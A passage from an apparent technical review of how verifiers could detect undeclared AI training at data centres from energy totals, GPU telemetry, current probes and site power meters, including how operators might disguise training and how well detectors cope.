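If the hidden work has to use the same 16-bit format as the declared work, its energy per operation rises to 0.76 pJ, g falls to 1, and the worst case is 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider this reasonable for a frontier model, arguing that developers would almost certainly train one in 16-bit arithmetic, but that already looks doubtful. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a large Nvidia model trained mainly with 4-bit multiplications, whose training error stayed, on average, within 0.4% of that in short 16-bit comparison runs. Nvidia's GB200 system is four times as fast in 4-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, based on peak speeds quoted in *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026). With g = 4 and the A100's other values, the worst case would be 1.56. It could be higher because 4-bit operations also tend to use less energy. In *Dissecting the NVIDIA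 Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025), a smaller chip of the same generation as the GB200 drew 17 W in 4-bit tests and 46 W in 8-bit tests.

### Which extra fact narrows the limit most

A verifier would rarely have only a meter. Kimpson and colleagues added facts and assumptions one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place:

| What the verifier adds | What changes | Worst case |
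|---|---|---|
| Check of the declared number format | Starting point | 1.16 |
| Re-execution of declared work, with clock speed and memory use known | H − L falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
| Assumption that hidden work resembles real language-model layers | c rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| Assumption that the chip has a program loaded throughout | U falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

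Re-execution brings the largest drop. The verifier runs the declared work again on its own chips and measures the energy used, instead of allowing for the whole range. This requires trustworthy records of what the site received and produced. The remaining 0.05 pJ is the researchers' allowance for differences between the verifier's chips and the operator's. They found differences of 2% to 3% between A100s, which would support a smaller allowance. If the verifier's chips were of a different make, the gap might be 0.2 pJ, and the worst case would be 0.54 pJ.

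Re-execution only works this well if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the site ran the job. Otherwise the operator may have used a lower voltage, and the energy measured on the verifier's chips won't apply. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that without this knowledge the limit would stay close to 1, so re-execution would achieve almost nothing. They suggest learning the clock speed from signed chip readings, a rule that fixes it, or an antenna beside the rack that picks up the chip's radio emissions, but none of these is ready for use. The clock speed is therefore the most valuable missing fact, though the table has no separate figure for it.

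The assumption about hidden work has the largest proportional effect, cutting the limit almost fivefold. The researchers got the 2.53 pJ figure by running a layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small open language model, on real text, using 8-bit integers for most of the arithmetic. Real data took several times as much energy per operation as multiplying zeros. With 2.53 pJ in the formula and no re-execution, the worst case is about 0.40, nearly as good as with re-execution alone. But this is an assumption about what a cheating operator would do, based on two configurations of one layer running inference. It would be wrong if a developer had a more efficient method of training.

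Most of the final limit of 0.059 comes from idle power. If the verifier could measure it directly at the site, the limit would fall to 0.030.

Liu and colleagues give some reason to think that re-execution could be precise on current chips too. Using exact counts of the operations and memory transfers a B200 had performed, they could predict its energy use with an average error of 0.69%. However, they got those counts from the chip itself, and nobody was trying to mislead them.

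Even the tightest limit could let an operator hide a lot of computation across a whole site. The 35,700 H100s at the 50 MW site have a combined peak of about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If the A100's limit of 0.059 of peak applied to them, which nobody has tested, the operator could hide 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, reaching 10²⁵ in 55 days and 10²⁶ in a year and a half. At its best, energy accounting might therefore catch a run that passed the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ within a few months, but not one that only just passed the European threshold of 10²⁵.

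### What the theory takes for granted

The formula assumes that the declared work took place. If an operator declared a busy inference service that had no users, all the energy attributed to it would be available for training, and h would be wrong. The verifier can therefore use the theory to answer the second question, whether the declared use accounts for the whole load, only after confirming by other means that the declared work took place, which is the first question.

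It also assumes a perfect meter. Random noise averages out over a long period, but a constant error, such as always reading 2% low, does not. The A100 figures come from the sensor on the chip, and *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that such sensors err by about 5% in either direction. A meter on the power cable would avoid relying on the operator's hardware, but it would also count cooling and losses in the power supply, which would make the idle term more uncertain.

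The measurements cover one chip model from 2020, on a machine where the researchers weren't allowed to fix the clock speed. They estimated from physics that voltage could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5, but the 1.10 to 2.19 pJ range doesn't include this effect. An operator who could set the clock might do better than 1.16. No version of the formula covers a whole site, where the operator can choose how to divide the declared work among thousands of chips.

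Kimpson and colleagues used only total electricity use, so their pessimism doesn't apply to how the load varies over time. A companion paper, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), examines that variation for signs of training.

### What this means for each declared use

Energy accounting works best for a bitcoin mine, because its machines use one format on data that always look random, so the energy per hash depends mostly on the model of machine. The time limit doesn't apply, though, because hidden training would need other chips and only the unexplained energy would restrict it. If the verifier knew the fleet's efficiency to within 5%, up to 2.5 MW could go unexplained. That is enough to run about 1,800 H100s, which would take more than five months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

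Scientific computing is much harder to verify, despite its good records. In Bhalachandra and colleagues' test, a 64-bit operation used between 12 and 21 pJ depending on the data, and the difference is enough energy for about 12 hidden 16-bit operations. The A100 is also about 16 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit. With these values and the same idle uncertainty, the formula gives a worst case in which hidden work uses about half the chip's full 16-bit capacity. A job log that lists only the program and the size of the problem would do little to lower that figure. The verifier would also need the input data and the settings. On a GB200, for example, a user can change one setting to run 32-bit multiplications on the chip's 16-bit circuits. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) found that this makes them about 40% more energy-efficient.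 Activity in the 16-bit circuits therefore doesn't prove that a chip is being used for training.

Rendering on GPUs mostly uses 32-bit arithmetic, which used the most energy per operation of any format in the A100 tests. One 32-bit operation uses 19.5 pJ, as much as 26 16-bit operations, so a small error in the expected energy use of a frame could hide many 16-bit operations. However, a frame is easy to render again, and a studio has little reason to refuse a verifier a sample.

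The owner of a rental cloud usually can't supply the formula's first input, the number of declared operations, because the tenants decide what to run. An energy total can still test a claim that chips are unrented. Ten thousand idle H100s should draw about 0.7 MW, or 1.2 MW if they have programs loaded, while the same chips could draw up to 7 MW in training. Uncertainty about data or number formats is far too small to explain that difference.

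Inference is the worst case in practice, because its energy per token depends on how long the chips sit idle between requests, as well as on request length and batch size. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded 756 GPUs at a university every second for a month. Chips running inference services there spent 61% of their time loaded but idle, and used 48% of their energy in that state. When the researchers replayed a recorded stream of requests on eight GPUs, concentrating the work on fewer of them cut energy use to 56% of the original, while average utilisation hardly changed. Answers became slower, but a verifier would have counted the same number of tokens.

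If 30 MW of the 50 MW site's power reached its GPUs, a difference of that size would be 13 MW. Decoding also spends much of its energy moving data from memory. Data movement barely affected the A100 results because the test program did so much arithmetic for each number it fetched, so the 1.10 to 2.19 pJ range is too narrow for a chatbot. Even replaying the service's real requests would predict its energy use only if the verifier kept the requests' original timing and used the same number of chips at the same clock speed.

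## Experiments that identify workloads from chip measurements

A chip's power draw varies over time in a pattern that depends on the program it is running. An energy total does not show this pattern. In 2026, researchers tested whether a verifier could recognise training from the pattern together with other measurements of individual chips. The results are far more encouraging than those for energy totals, though they come from single machines with at most eight GPUs.

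### Telemetry from nine GPU models

Nvidia's GPUs constantly measure their own condition and report the readings, called telemetry, to software on the computer that houses them. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine of these readings once a second: power draw, temperature, memory in use, how busy the processor and the memory were, the clock speeds of both, and the data sent and received over the link to the rest of the computer. Collecting these readings doesn't slow the chip, and none of them contain a model's weights or its data.

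The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, a data-centre chip of the same generation as the GB200. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included 65 runs of scientific computing, 36 of cryptocurrency mining, 36 of rendering or video processing, and 34 with the GPU idle. The average run lasted less than three minutes.

Software divided the recordings into 30-second windows and computed 166 features of each, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, then classified each window as training or not. On runs that were not used to build the classifier, it labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others.

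The pattern of measurements over time mattered. A simpler test would measure how much arithmetic a program does per byte fetched from memory, which is high for training. Rahman and Tajdari measured this ratio for 286 configurations on an H100, nearly all of them inference, and 101 fell within the range for training. Prefill came especially close to training, as expected, since it resembles the forward pass.

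A chip's average power doesn't show whether it is training a model or running inference. A chip that draws 600 watts might be training slowly or serving customers quickly. Some researchers argue that training will always be hard to hide because it takes three times as much computation per token as inference, but this difference helps less than it seems to because telemetry doesn't record how many tokens a chip processes.

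A false-alarm rate of 3.06% is good for an experiment but high for a site. If the 50 MW site really ran inference on all 35,700 of its H100s, the classifier would wrongly flag about 1,100 of them at any moment, and each chip about 88 times a day. A verifier would have to combine results from many windows and many chips before acting. This works well if the errors are random, but poorly if the classifier repeatedly misclassifies the same program.

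Rahman and Tajdari give only a combined false-alarm rate, about 3%, for inference and all non-AI work, so a verifier can't quote an error rate for a mine, a rendering farm or a laboratory. Mining made up about 7% of those runs. If the runs were of similar length, the classifier could have flagged nearly half the mining windows and nothing else, and the combined rate would still have been about 3%. The actual error rate for mining is probably lower. In another test, a classifier developed with data from all nine GPUs made no mistakes on new runs of undisguised work, so most of the false alarms may result from training the classifier to catch disguised AI training.

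A real site will also have programs and chips that are new to the classifier. When the researchers left one undisguised workload at a time out of training, accuracy on the missing workload averaged 97.6%. When they left out one GPU model at a time, the classifier was always right on eight of the nine models and over 99% right on the other, the B200. It needed varied training examples, though. A classifier trained on a single consumer card was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips. The experiments didn't include a service answering many users at once, which is what most inference sites would declare.

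Disguising training lowered detection rates in some tests. In the hardest telemetry case, where the evader had been able to study an earlier version of the classifier, the rate fell to between 43% and 87%. A verifier therefore has good reason to keep its classifier secret.

### Who controls the readings

An operator who controls the software that reports telemetry could invent readings, or save real ones while the chips run the declared workload and resend them later. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, says that there is currently no way to tell such readings from real ones. *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, the Manifund funding page for Rahman's next project, describes weaknesses in Nvidia's software and in any operating system that runs beside the AI job.

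The results for telemetry therefore apply to a hostile operator only if the chips have protections they lack today. Rahman and Tajdari list three. The monitoring program must read the values from a source that the operator can't alter. The chip must sign the values so that nobody can replace them on the way to the verifier. And the monitoring program must be able to prove that nobody has modified it, because otherwise an operator could install a version that labels everything as inference.

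The problem is smaller when the suspect is a customer of a rental cloud, because the provider runs the underlying system and can read the telemetry itself, while the customer controls only their own programs.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looked for measurements that would still be useful if the operator had tampered with both the computer and the chip. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, which comes late if the GPU is busy with something else. In one version, which tests the memory, the verifier stores 60 GB of random data in an H100's 80 GB of memory and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a calculation that depends on the data. If the operator has moved the data off the chip to make room for a large model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower link. In tests, this delayed the answer by more than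 350 milliseconds.

A delay of that size is easy to measure, but it shows only that something else was using the memory. Monfared and colleagues tested the method against inference but not training, and have not yet set thresholds or measured how often it would be wrong. The stored data also takes up three-quarters of the chip's memory, so the test would suit chips that an operator declares idle or unrented better than chips with declared work.

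An external probe does not rely on the operator's software. The verifier owns the probe and reads it with separate equipment, so unless the operator tampers with the probe, the only way to change the reading is to change what the chip does. Baker and colleagues favour sensors outside the chip for this reason, although someone would have to make and install them. An operator who can reach the cable could move or damage the probe, so it also needs physical protection.

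Even a cheap meter can detect power use that a GPU's telemetry misses. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer connected to a household smart plug. For ordinary workloads, each extra watt that the GPU reported came with about 0.97 extra watts at the wall, so the telemetry was accurate when nobody had tampered with it. In some of the disguised runs, the rest of the computer, which the GPU's telemetry does not cover, drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work.

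Probes can reveal too much. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* notes that researchers have used electromagnetic signals from chips to reconstruct the structure of AI models. A company might accept a verifier who collects nine readings a second but refuse one who records the electric current thousands of times a second.

### The power dip during a weight update

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil to the power supply of an H200, the successor to the H100. The coil is a flexible loop that detects changes in a cable's current from the magnetic field around it. It took ten million measurements a second in five-second recordings. The coil doesn't register steady current, so it can't replace a meter for measuring total energy use.

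The experiment used 17 open language models with between 4 billion and 21 billion weights, each recorded ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training. Ten recordings of each of 25 non-AI workloads brought the total to 930. A classifier sorted recordings of models not used to train it into training, inference and non-AI work, and was right 97% of the time. Labeling every recording "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

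The clearest sign of training was the weight update. During the forward and backward passes, the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory on a whole batch of data, so its arithmetic units stay busy and draw a lot of power. During the update, it fetches every weight, the correction for that weight, and usually some running averages of earlier corrections. It does a few simple sums with these and writes the results back. Memory speed limits this step, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time and the power drops.

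The dip is short. As a rough estimate, suppose a model has 14 billion weights and the chip reads four numbers and writes three for each weight, at two bytes per number, for a total of 196 GB. The H200's memory can move about 4.8 TB a second, so the weight update takes at least 40 milliseconds. A whole training step for a model of this size took about a second in the experiment. Inference doesn't produce this dip because it has no weight update.

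Telemetry that takes one reading a second will miss most dips of that length. But a probe can be much slower than the one in the experiment, because almost all the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles per second. Accuracy was still about 95% with only 38,000 measurements a second.

The dip also helped identify disguised training. In the hardest case, the main classifier detected between 48% and 88% of the recordings, and a separate check for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

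The 97% result doesn't show how well a probe could tell a training site from a cryptocurrency mine, because the experiment included no real mining, rendering or simulation programs. Its non-AI workloads were small routines such as sorting numbers, multiplying matrices and computing Fourier transforms. "Inference" meant prefill only, so the classifier wasn't tested on decode, which takes up much of the time at a real service. The researchers also chose settings that ensured every training recording contained at least one complete weight update.

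Fitting probes to a large site would be difficult for a more basic reason. The H200 in the experiment was a plug-in card with its own power cable. In most large training clusters, the chips sit on shared boards and there is no separate cable to clamp. Price is a smaller problem, since Manifund's budget lists a Rogowski coil at $150. A probe on the supply to a whole server would record several chips at once, which Gargiulo and Kulp did not test. (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* goes further and simulates a single meter for a whole site.)

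### Learning only the declared work

Both classifiers learn what training looks like from examples, so the verifier has to anticipate how an operator might train. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggested instead recording the permitted work on the operator's own chips and later flagging anything that looks different. Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) appears to be the first to test this idea with an external probe.

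Kimpson used one H200, a similar coil and a very small language model, with 168 million weights. The declared work consisted of decode, prefill and idle time. Building the monitor took four steps:

1. Record just under an hour of declared work, spread over several days, and compute 25 features for every five-second window.
2. Fit a model to these windows that scores how unusual a new window is. The model sees no examples of training.
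3. Make separate recordings of declared work and set the threshold at the score that only 5% of their windows exceed.
4. Score the latest five seconds of current every second, and start an alarm when three of the last five scores are above the threshold.

On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 training episodes, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, within declared inference. Kimpson excluded four from the results because the recording cut them short. The monitor detected all of the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds from the first training step to the alarm. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

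That false-alarm rate is uncertain because the chip ran decode for only 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours and was idle the rest of the time. The monitor raised no alarms during those 28 minutes, but with so little data, the true rate during decode could be as high as six an hour. The test day included no prefill. Even one false alarm every 8.8 hours would mean about 4,000 an hour at a site with 35,700 chips, if each had its own monitor.

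Kimpson also trained a conventional classifier on recordings from the same chip, including examples of training. It also detected all 188 episodes, with three false alarms during the 28 minutes of decode. This is too little data to say which method is more accurate. The declared-work test has the practical advantage that the verifier doesn't need examples of every way to train a model.

### Failures that the verifier can and can't notice

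The verifier's recordings of declared work, which Kimpson calls the reference, have to be complete and honest. They have two jobs, teaching the model what is normal and setting the threshold, and mistakes in them have different effects:

| Model learned from | Threshold set with | Hidden training | Declared work | Would the verifier notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | Caught all 188 episodes | One false alarm | No fault to notice |
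| Decode | Decode | 164 of 188 began with the alarm already on | Flagged all prefill and idle | Yes |
| Decode | Decode, idle | Missed all 188 | No alarms | No |

In the second row, the monitor is useless, but the verifier can tell that something is wrong because the alarm is on almost constantly while the chip is idle. The failure in the third row is much more dangerous. The model has never learned what idle looks like, so it scores idle windows as very unusual. The verifier used those windows to set the threshold, which therefore ends up above the scores of hidden training. The monitor then never raises an alarm, so it looks like a monitor at an honest site.

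An operator could cause the same kind of failure by training while the verifier records the windows used to set the threshold. When training made up only about 5% of those windows, the monitor missed every window of the hidden run that most resembled declared work, and still raised no alarms on declared work.

A verifier can test for this by running known training on the chip and checking that the monitor flags it. The correctly built monitor flagged all the known training, while the monitor in the third row flagged 0.17% of it, so a single test would have exposed the fault. However, a monitor can pass this test and still miss hidden training. When Kimpson added training to the threshold recordings, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the hidden run, because ordinary training looks so unlike inference that it stayed above even the raised threshold. The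 test is therefore useful only if the known training resembles the declared work about as closely as hidden training would.

The verifier also has to be sure that no training happens during the recordings. Baker and colleagues suggest making them on the verifier's own hardware. That would prevent the operator from interfering, but the recordings would then have to match chips that the verifier doesn't own, and Kimpson did not test whether they do. Similarly, nuclear inspectors who compare a warhead with a recorded template must first establish that the template came from a real warhead.

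A reference needs data from more than one session. One built from a few minutes of a single run flagged 29% of the decode that Kimpson recorded on other days. The full reference, which covered several days, flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows, but some of those windows had been used to build it.

### "Is this training?" or "Is this the declared work?"

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means the chip did something undeclared, which might not have been training. During undeclared non-AI work, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time, and the scores were in the same range as those for hidden training. The monitor also flagged a training run that discarded every weight update, leaving the model unchanged. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but the verifier would need other evidence to interpret it.

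A classifier addresses the more relevant question, but it can mislabel honest work with high confidence if that kind of work was missing from its training data. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings and tested them on new recordings. The version built with examples of disguised training caught all three runs of one kind of hidden training, but it also labeled every window of declared prefill as training. The version built only from ordinary work wrongly flagged 2.4% of prefill, but missed one of the hidden runs. These exact rates may not carry over, because the two studies used different equipment and the rebuilt classifier was less accurate than the original even on the original recordings. Still, a verifier who installed the first version at an inference site could get a false alarm whenever the service spent a few seconds processing prompts.

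The declared-work test is best suited to cryptocurrency mines. A GPU mine runs the same few programs all day, so the verifier could record all of them and ask the operator about any other work on the chips. It wouldn't matter much whether that work was training or rendering, because the operator declared neither. Nobody has tried this with real mining software, but it should be easier than the case Kimpson tested. The test is unnecessary for ASIC miners, which can't train a model, so at a site only partly converted from ASICs to GPUs, the verifier would need probes only in the halls with GPUs.

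Users of **a scientific laboratory** run hundreds of programs and keep changing them, which is why the classifier that Karimi and colleagues built for Summit's jobs became so much less accurate within three months. Any reference would soon be out of date, and the alarm would be on almost all the time. It is better to test whether a job is training, but an honest laboratory will often be training models, so a classifier that detects training is most useful alongside the job log. If it finds training on 500 nodes and the log lists a climate model on those nodes, the verifier can ask about that mismatch.

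A laboratory that has declared a training run could also use a reference to support its claim. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026) describes a test, conducted on a single GPU, that learned only from the training of Llama models, a family of language models from Meta. The test recognised the training of Qwen, a Chinese family, as similar. Inference and the training of an image classifier were clearly different, while the training of BERT, an older kind of language model, was near the boundary. A test like this might confirm that a declared job is language-model training, but it couldn't show which model the laboratory was training.

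A rental cloud can't use the declared-work test for most of its load because it doesn't know what its customers will run. It would have to look for training, and telemetry is a reasonable way to do this if the verifier trusts the provider. The provider could flag only customers with high scores to avoid bothering honest ones, while a regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms. If the provider is the suspect, the verifier needs external probes or chips with protected telemetry.

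An inference service falls in between. If it runs a few models on stable software, the verifier could record each of them. A large service runs many models, changes them often and handles requests of every length, and Kimpson did not test how quickly the reference would have to grow. Better data for such tests are starting to appear. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) is a collection of labelled power recordings. Most of its fine-tuning recordings come from groups of four GPUs, and its inference recordings vary the number of simultaneous requests, their length and the pattern in which they arrive. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* proposes publishing labelled telemetry from real training runs on public machines such as Alps, which would extend the evidence to far larger jobs.

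More data won't help a classifier recognize when chips are generating text for reinforcement learning or distillation. The classifier would correctly label that work as inference, and a declared-work test at an inference site would accept it.

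## Simulated detection of training at a site's power meter

Monitoring every chip at a 50 MW site would take tens of thousands of probes. A single meter on the main supply would be much easier to install and guard, but it would record only the combined power of every chip, fan and pump. A large training run may still be visible in that total, because thousands of chips work and wait in unison. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated such a meter and found that software could nearly always tell a site running one big training job from a site running mostly inference. But other ordinary loads can produce the same pattern, and operators have started installing equipment that removes it.

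### Why the whole site rises and falls together

Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia report in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) that a GPU in a training run can draw nearly its maximum power while computing and little more than its idle power while exchanging results with other GPUs. In their recording of a large job on H100 racks, most of the variation in power was at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 Hz (cycles per second).

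Kimpson and his co-authors had no recordings from a real site, so they generated their training loads with a model from Ko and Zhu's (2025) study of power grid stability, *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. In this model, a run repeats its cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, computes for 55% to 80% of each cycle, and draws about 30% less power during the exchange. At the simulated site, one main run uses 90% of the computing power and smaller training jobs use the rest. About a quarter of the site's peak load is constant overhead. With those proportions, the power draw of a 50 MW site would swing by about 10 MW roughly once a second.

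Inference servers also have busy and quiet moments, but at different times, because each handles its own requests and the software adds and removes requests at every step. Suppose the 50 MW site has 4,460 servers with eight H100s each, and each server's power swings by 2 kW. If they all swing together, as in training, the site's power swings by 9 MW. If they swing independently, most of the changes cancel out. The total swing then grows only with the square root of the number of servers and is about 0.13 MW.

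Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) also states that inference "does not create similar electrical patterns". Ko and Zhu had no model of inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built one based on how serving software schedules work. To make the test harder, they gave the model large power fluctuations, as if the whole site were a single service. They have not checked the model against real measurements.

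### Following a line that drifts

A power spectrum shows how much of a load's variation happens at each frequency. A steady training run produces a tall, narrow peak, called a line, at its iteration cadence. Searching for a peak at one fixed frequency works poorly because the cadence drifts. No step finishes until the slowest chip does, so one overheated GPU or congested link slows the whole run, sometimes for hours.

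The detector tracks the line as its frequency changes, using a method that engineers developed for sonar and physicists later adopted to search for gravitational waves. The software divides five minutes of readings into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half, and computes the spectrum of each frame. For each of 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, it then calculates L, the natural logarithm of the bin's power divided by the median power in that frame. L is 0 for a bin at the median and 2.3 for a bin with ten times the median power.

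A path consists of one bin from each frame. The software finds the path with the highest score:

**V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]**

Here N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the bin that the path uses in frame j, and λ is 1. The software adds up L along the path, subtracts one point for every bin the path moves between frames, and divides by N. The penalty stops a path from jumping between random peaks but lets it follow a real cadence as it changes.

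For example, suppose a line has 20 times the median power in every frame and moves by one bin 12 times in the five minutes. Then V = ln 20 − 12/36 ≈ 2.7. Only 1% of the simulated windows without a large training run exceeded the threshold of about 0.91. An inference recording used as an illustration scored 0.73.

### Detection rates

The tracker detected every training run when the cadence's typical drift was 0.4 Hz or less, and 96% at the largest drift tested, 1.5 Hz. A good fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs when there was no drift, but only 59% at a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. Each rate comes from 200 five-minute windows with a main training run and 200 without. The windows without a main run still included small training and fine-tuning jobs, so the task was to detect a dominant run rather than any training at all.

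A 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window is too high for a meter that runs all day, because an honest site would set off about three alarms over the day's 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore kept a running product across windows. A window that scores higher than 99% of windows from honest sites multiplies the product by 5, while a typical window from an honest site multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm goes off when the product passes 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, it went off three times.

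The researchers also tested eight ways of hiding the cadence, each at several strengths. The tracker still detected at least 95% of windows in 43 of 46 cases, and the other three required a great deal of time or extra computation from the operator. The most effective method, a later refinement, hid 73% of windows. Over a full day, the combined test still caught 87% of the runs that used this method, but watching for longer would have caught almost none of the rest.

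That method didn't slow the chips down, but the model learned less from the same amount of computation. In a trial, the operator needed 93% more computation to reach the same result, so a run that would take 8 days on the 50 MW site's H100s would take more than 15. The trial used a model with only 30 million weights, and the increase could be quite different for a frontier model.

### The meter and the data that utilities hold

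The detector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A meter that averages over a full second combines the high and low parts of a one-second cycle and reports nearly the same number every time. Detection fell to 32% with one-second averaging, and to 33% with one reading a second. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling, as a well-designed meter should, needs about 3.4 readings a second instead of two.

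| Source of data | Readings | Fast enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Utility interval data | Every 5 to 15 minutes | No |
| Grid control systems (SCADA) | Every 1 to 5 seconds | No |
| Rack power supplies at one 150 MW cluster | One-second averages, logged every few seconds | No |
| Phasor measurement units | 30 to 120 a second | Yes |

Choukse and colleagues report that utilities normally compare planned and actual use over the intervals in the first row. A 15-minute interval contains about 900 one-second training steps, so its average can't show their cadence. The operator's records may not be frequent enough to show it either. The rack figures come from *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), which describes a cluster of about 83,000 GB200 accelerators.

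Grid operators have faster instruments called phasor measurement units, which many utilities have installed at substations. These units estimate the size and timing of the voltage and current many times a second. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, found that they record a 1 Hz swing at its full size. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) recommends testing live data from these units when a large load connects to the grid, although Henry, in *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*, notes that the guidance is voluntary. If a utility already has a unit on a site's supply and will share the data, a verifier might not need a new meter, but a foreign verifier would have to decide whether to trust the utility.

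### Recordings from real sites

Phasor measurements have revealed a similar rhythm at a real site. In July 2025, engineers at the American utility Dominion Energy noticed swings of 10 to 15 MW on a transmission line. They first suspected that a nearby line outage had made the grid unstable, but the swings came from a 100 MW data centre whose load was already cycling at 0.4 Hz before the outage (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026, *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*).

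In about a year of records from the same site, the load cycled at several different frequencies, each lasting at least several days. It cycled at 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024, but 0.2 Hz was the most common frequency overall. In December 2024 the frequency changed continuously, which supports building a detector that can follow it. In 2025 it mostly stayed constant.

Mishra and colleagues don't say what the computers were doing, so this case shows that a site-wide cycle can be visible from the grid but not that training caused it. It also suggests that the detector searches too narrow a range, since its band starts at 0.3 Hz, or one cycle about every 3.3 seconds. Uptime Institute describes training swings every few seconds, and Choukse and colleagues give intervals from less than a second to tens of seconds. A verifier could use longer frames to search for slower cycles. The tracker might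 pick up a fainter line at a multiple of the main frequency, such as 0.4 Hz for a 0.2 Hz cycle, but the simulation didn't test this.

The best public measurements of known AI jobs are on a much smaller scale. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, recorded the power of H100 servers ten times a second. When they trained an image model on 16 servers with four GPUs each, total power varied between about 12 and 48 kW. The variation grew in proportion to the number of servers, as expected if the servers work in step. But much of it came from pauses to evaluate the model, so it isn't a clean measurement of the rhythm of training iterations.

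Vercellino and colleagues also simulated power profiles of whole sites from the server measurements, in one-minute steps. These profiles can't show the cadence, but they indicate what a verifier could learn from ordinary utility data. A 10 MW site running training and fine-tuning jobs and a 1 MW inference site both had a daily rhythm. With 60% of the servers in use on average, peak power was 1.54 times the average at the training site and 1.52 times at the inference site. At 80%, the ratios were 1.24 and 1.21. A verifier with only interval data would struggle to tell the two sites apart.

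### Innocent loads with the same cycle

The detector finds a persistent cycle whatever the cause. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train nothing:

- a non-AI program that repeats about once a second
- an inference service whose requests arrive in regular bursts
- a chip's power control cycling on its own
- a program that computes the changes training would make to a model but never applies them
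- a program that goes through every step of training and discards the result.

They tested these loads with three classifiers more elaborate than the tracker. Each classifier flagged at least 97% of the recordings of every load.

The researchers deliberately gave all five loads a training-like cycle, so the high rates are not surprising. The test doesn't measure how common such loads are at real sites, but it shows that the 1% false-alarm rate applies only to mixed inference like that in the simulation. Combining windows doesn't help, because these loads keep cycling, just as training does. If a load scores above all the honest windows used for comparison, the combined test raises an alarm after two windows, or ten minutes.

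False alarms are likely at a scientific computing centre, because some simulations keep many machines working in step, much as training does. A centre or rental cloud may also be training models openly, and the meter can't show which job produced a signal. An alarm at these sites is therefore weak evidence of undeclared training. It would be stronger evidence at a rendering farm or a cryptocurrency mine, where the machines don't wait for one another.

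Some kinds of inference could also be mistaken for training. In batch inference, such as testing a model on a large set of questions, the chips may repeat similar forward passes for hours. Some services also reserve a group of servers for prefill, and under constant demand these can alternate regularly between computing and sending data. Kimpson and colleagues warn about both cases but did not simulate them. The power swings of servers running independently would still mostly cancel out, so the risk is greatest where one job keeps many servers synchronized.

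The chips' own power control is probably a smaller problem at a large site. On an A100, it produced a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. If each of 35,700 chips had such a cycle with a swing of 30 watts, and the cycles were independent, together they would add only about 6 kW to the site's variation, compared with the 10 MW swing from training.

Faults in power equipment can produce much bigger swings. Chatterjee and colleagues report that a Texas cryptocurrency mine's load oscillated by 50 MW about 23 times a second in October 2024. A phasor unit taking 30 readings a second was too slow to follow this and recorded a 25 MW oscillation at 7.5 Hz instead. A meter taking two readings a second could show the same fault as a cycle of about 1 Hz, in the middle of the training band. This is a good reason to buy a faster meter than the detector strictly needs.

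Physicists who search for gravitational waves keep lists of the lines that their own equipment produces, and a verifier could keep a similar list for each site. The verifier would need access to the hardware to make the list and would have to keep the list secret from the operator. If the operator attributes the cycle to a particular declared job, the verifier could ask the operator to pause that job and check whether the line disappears. The verifier could then use a probe on a few of the chips to look for the power dip of a weight update.

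### Power smoothing

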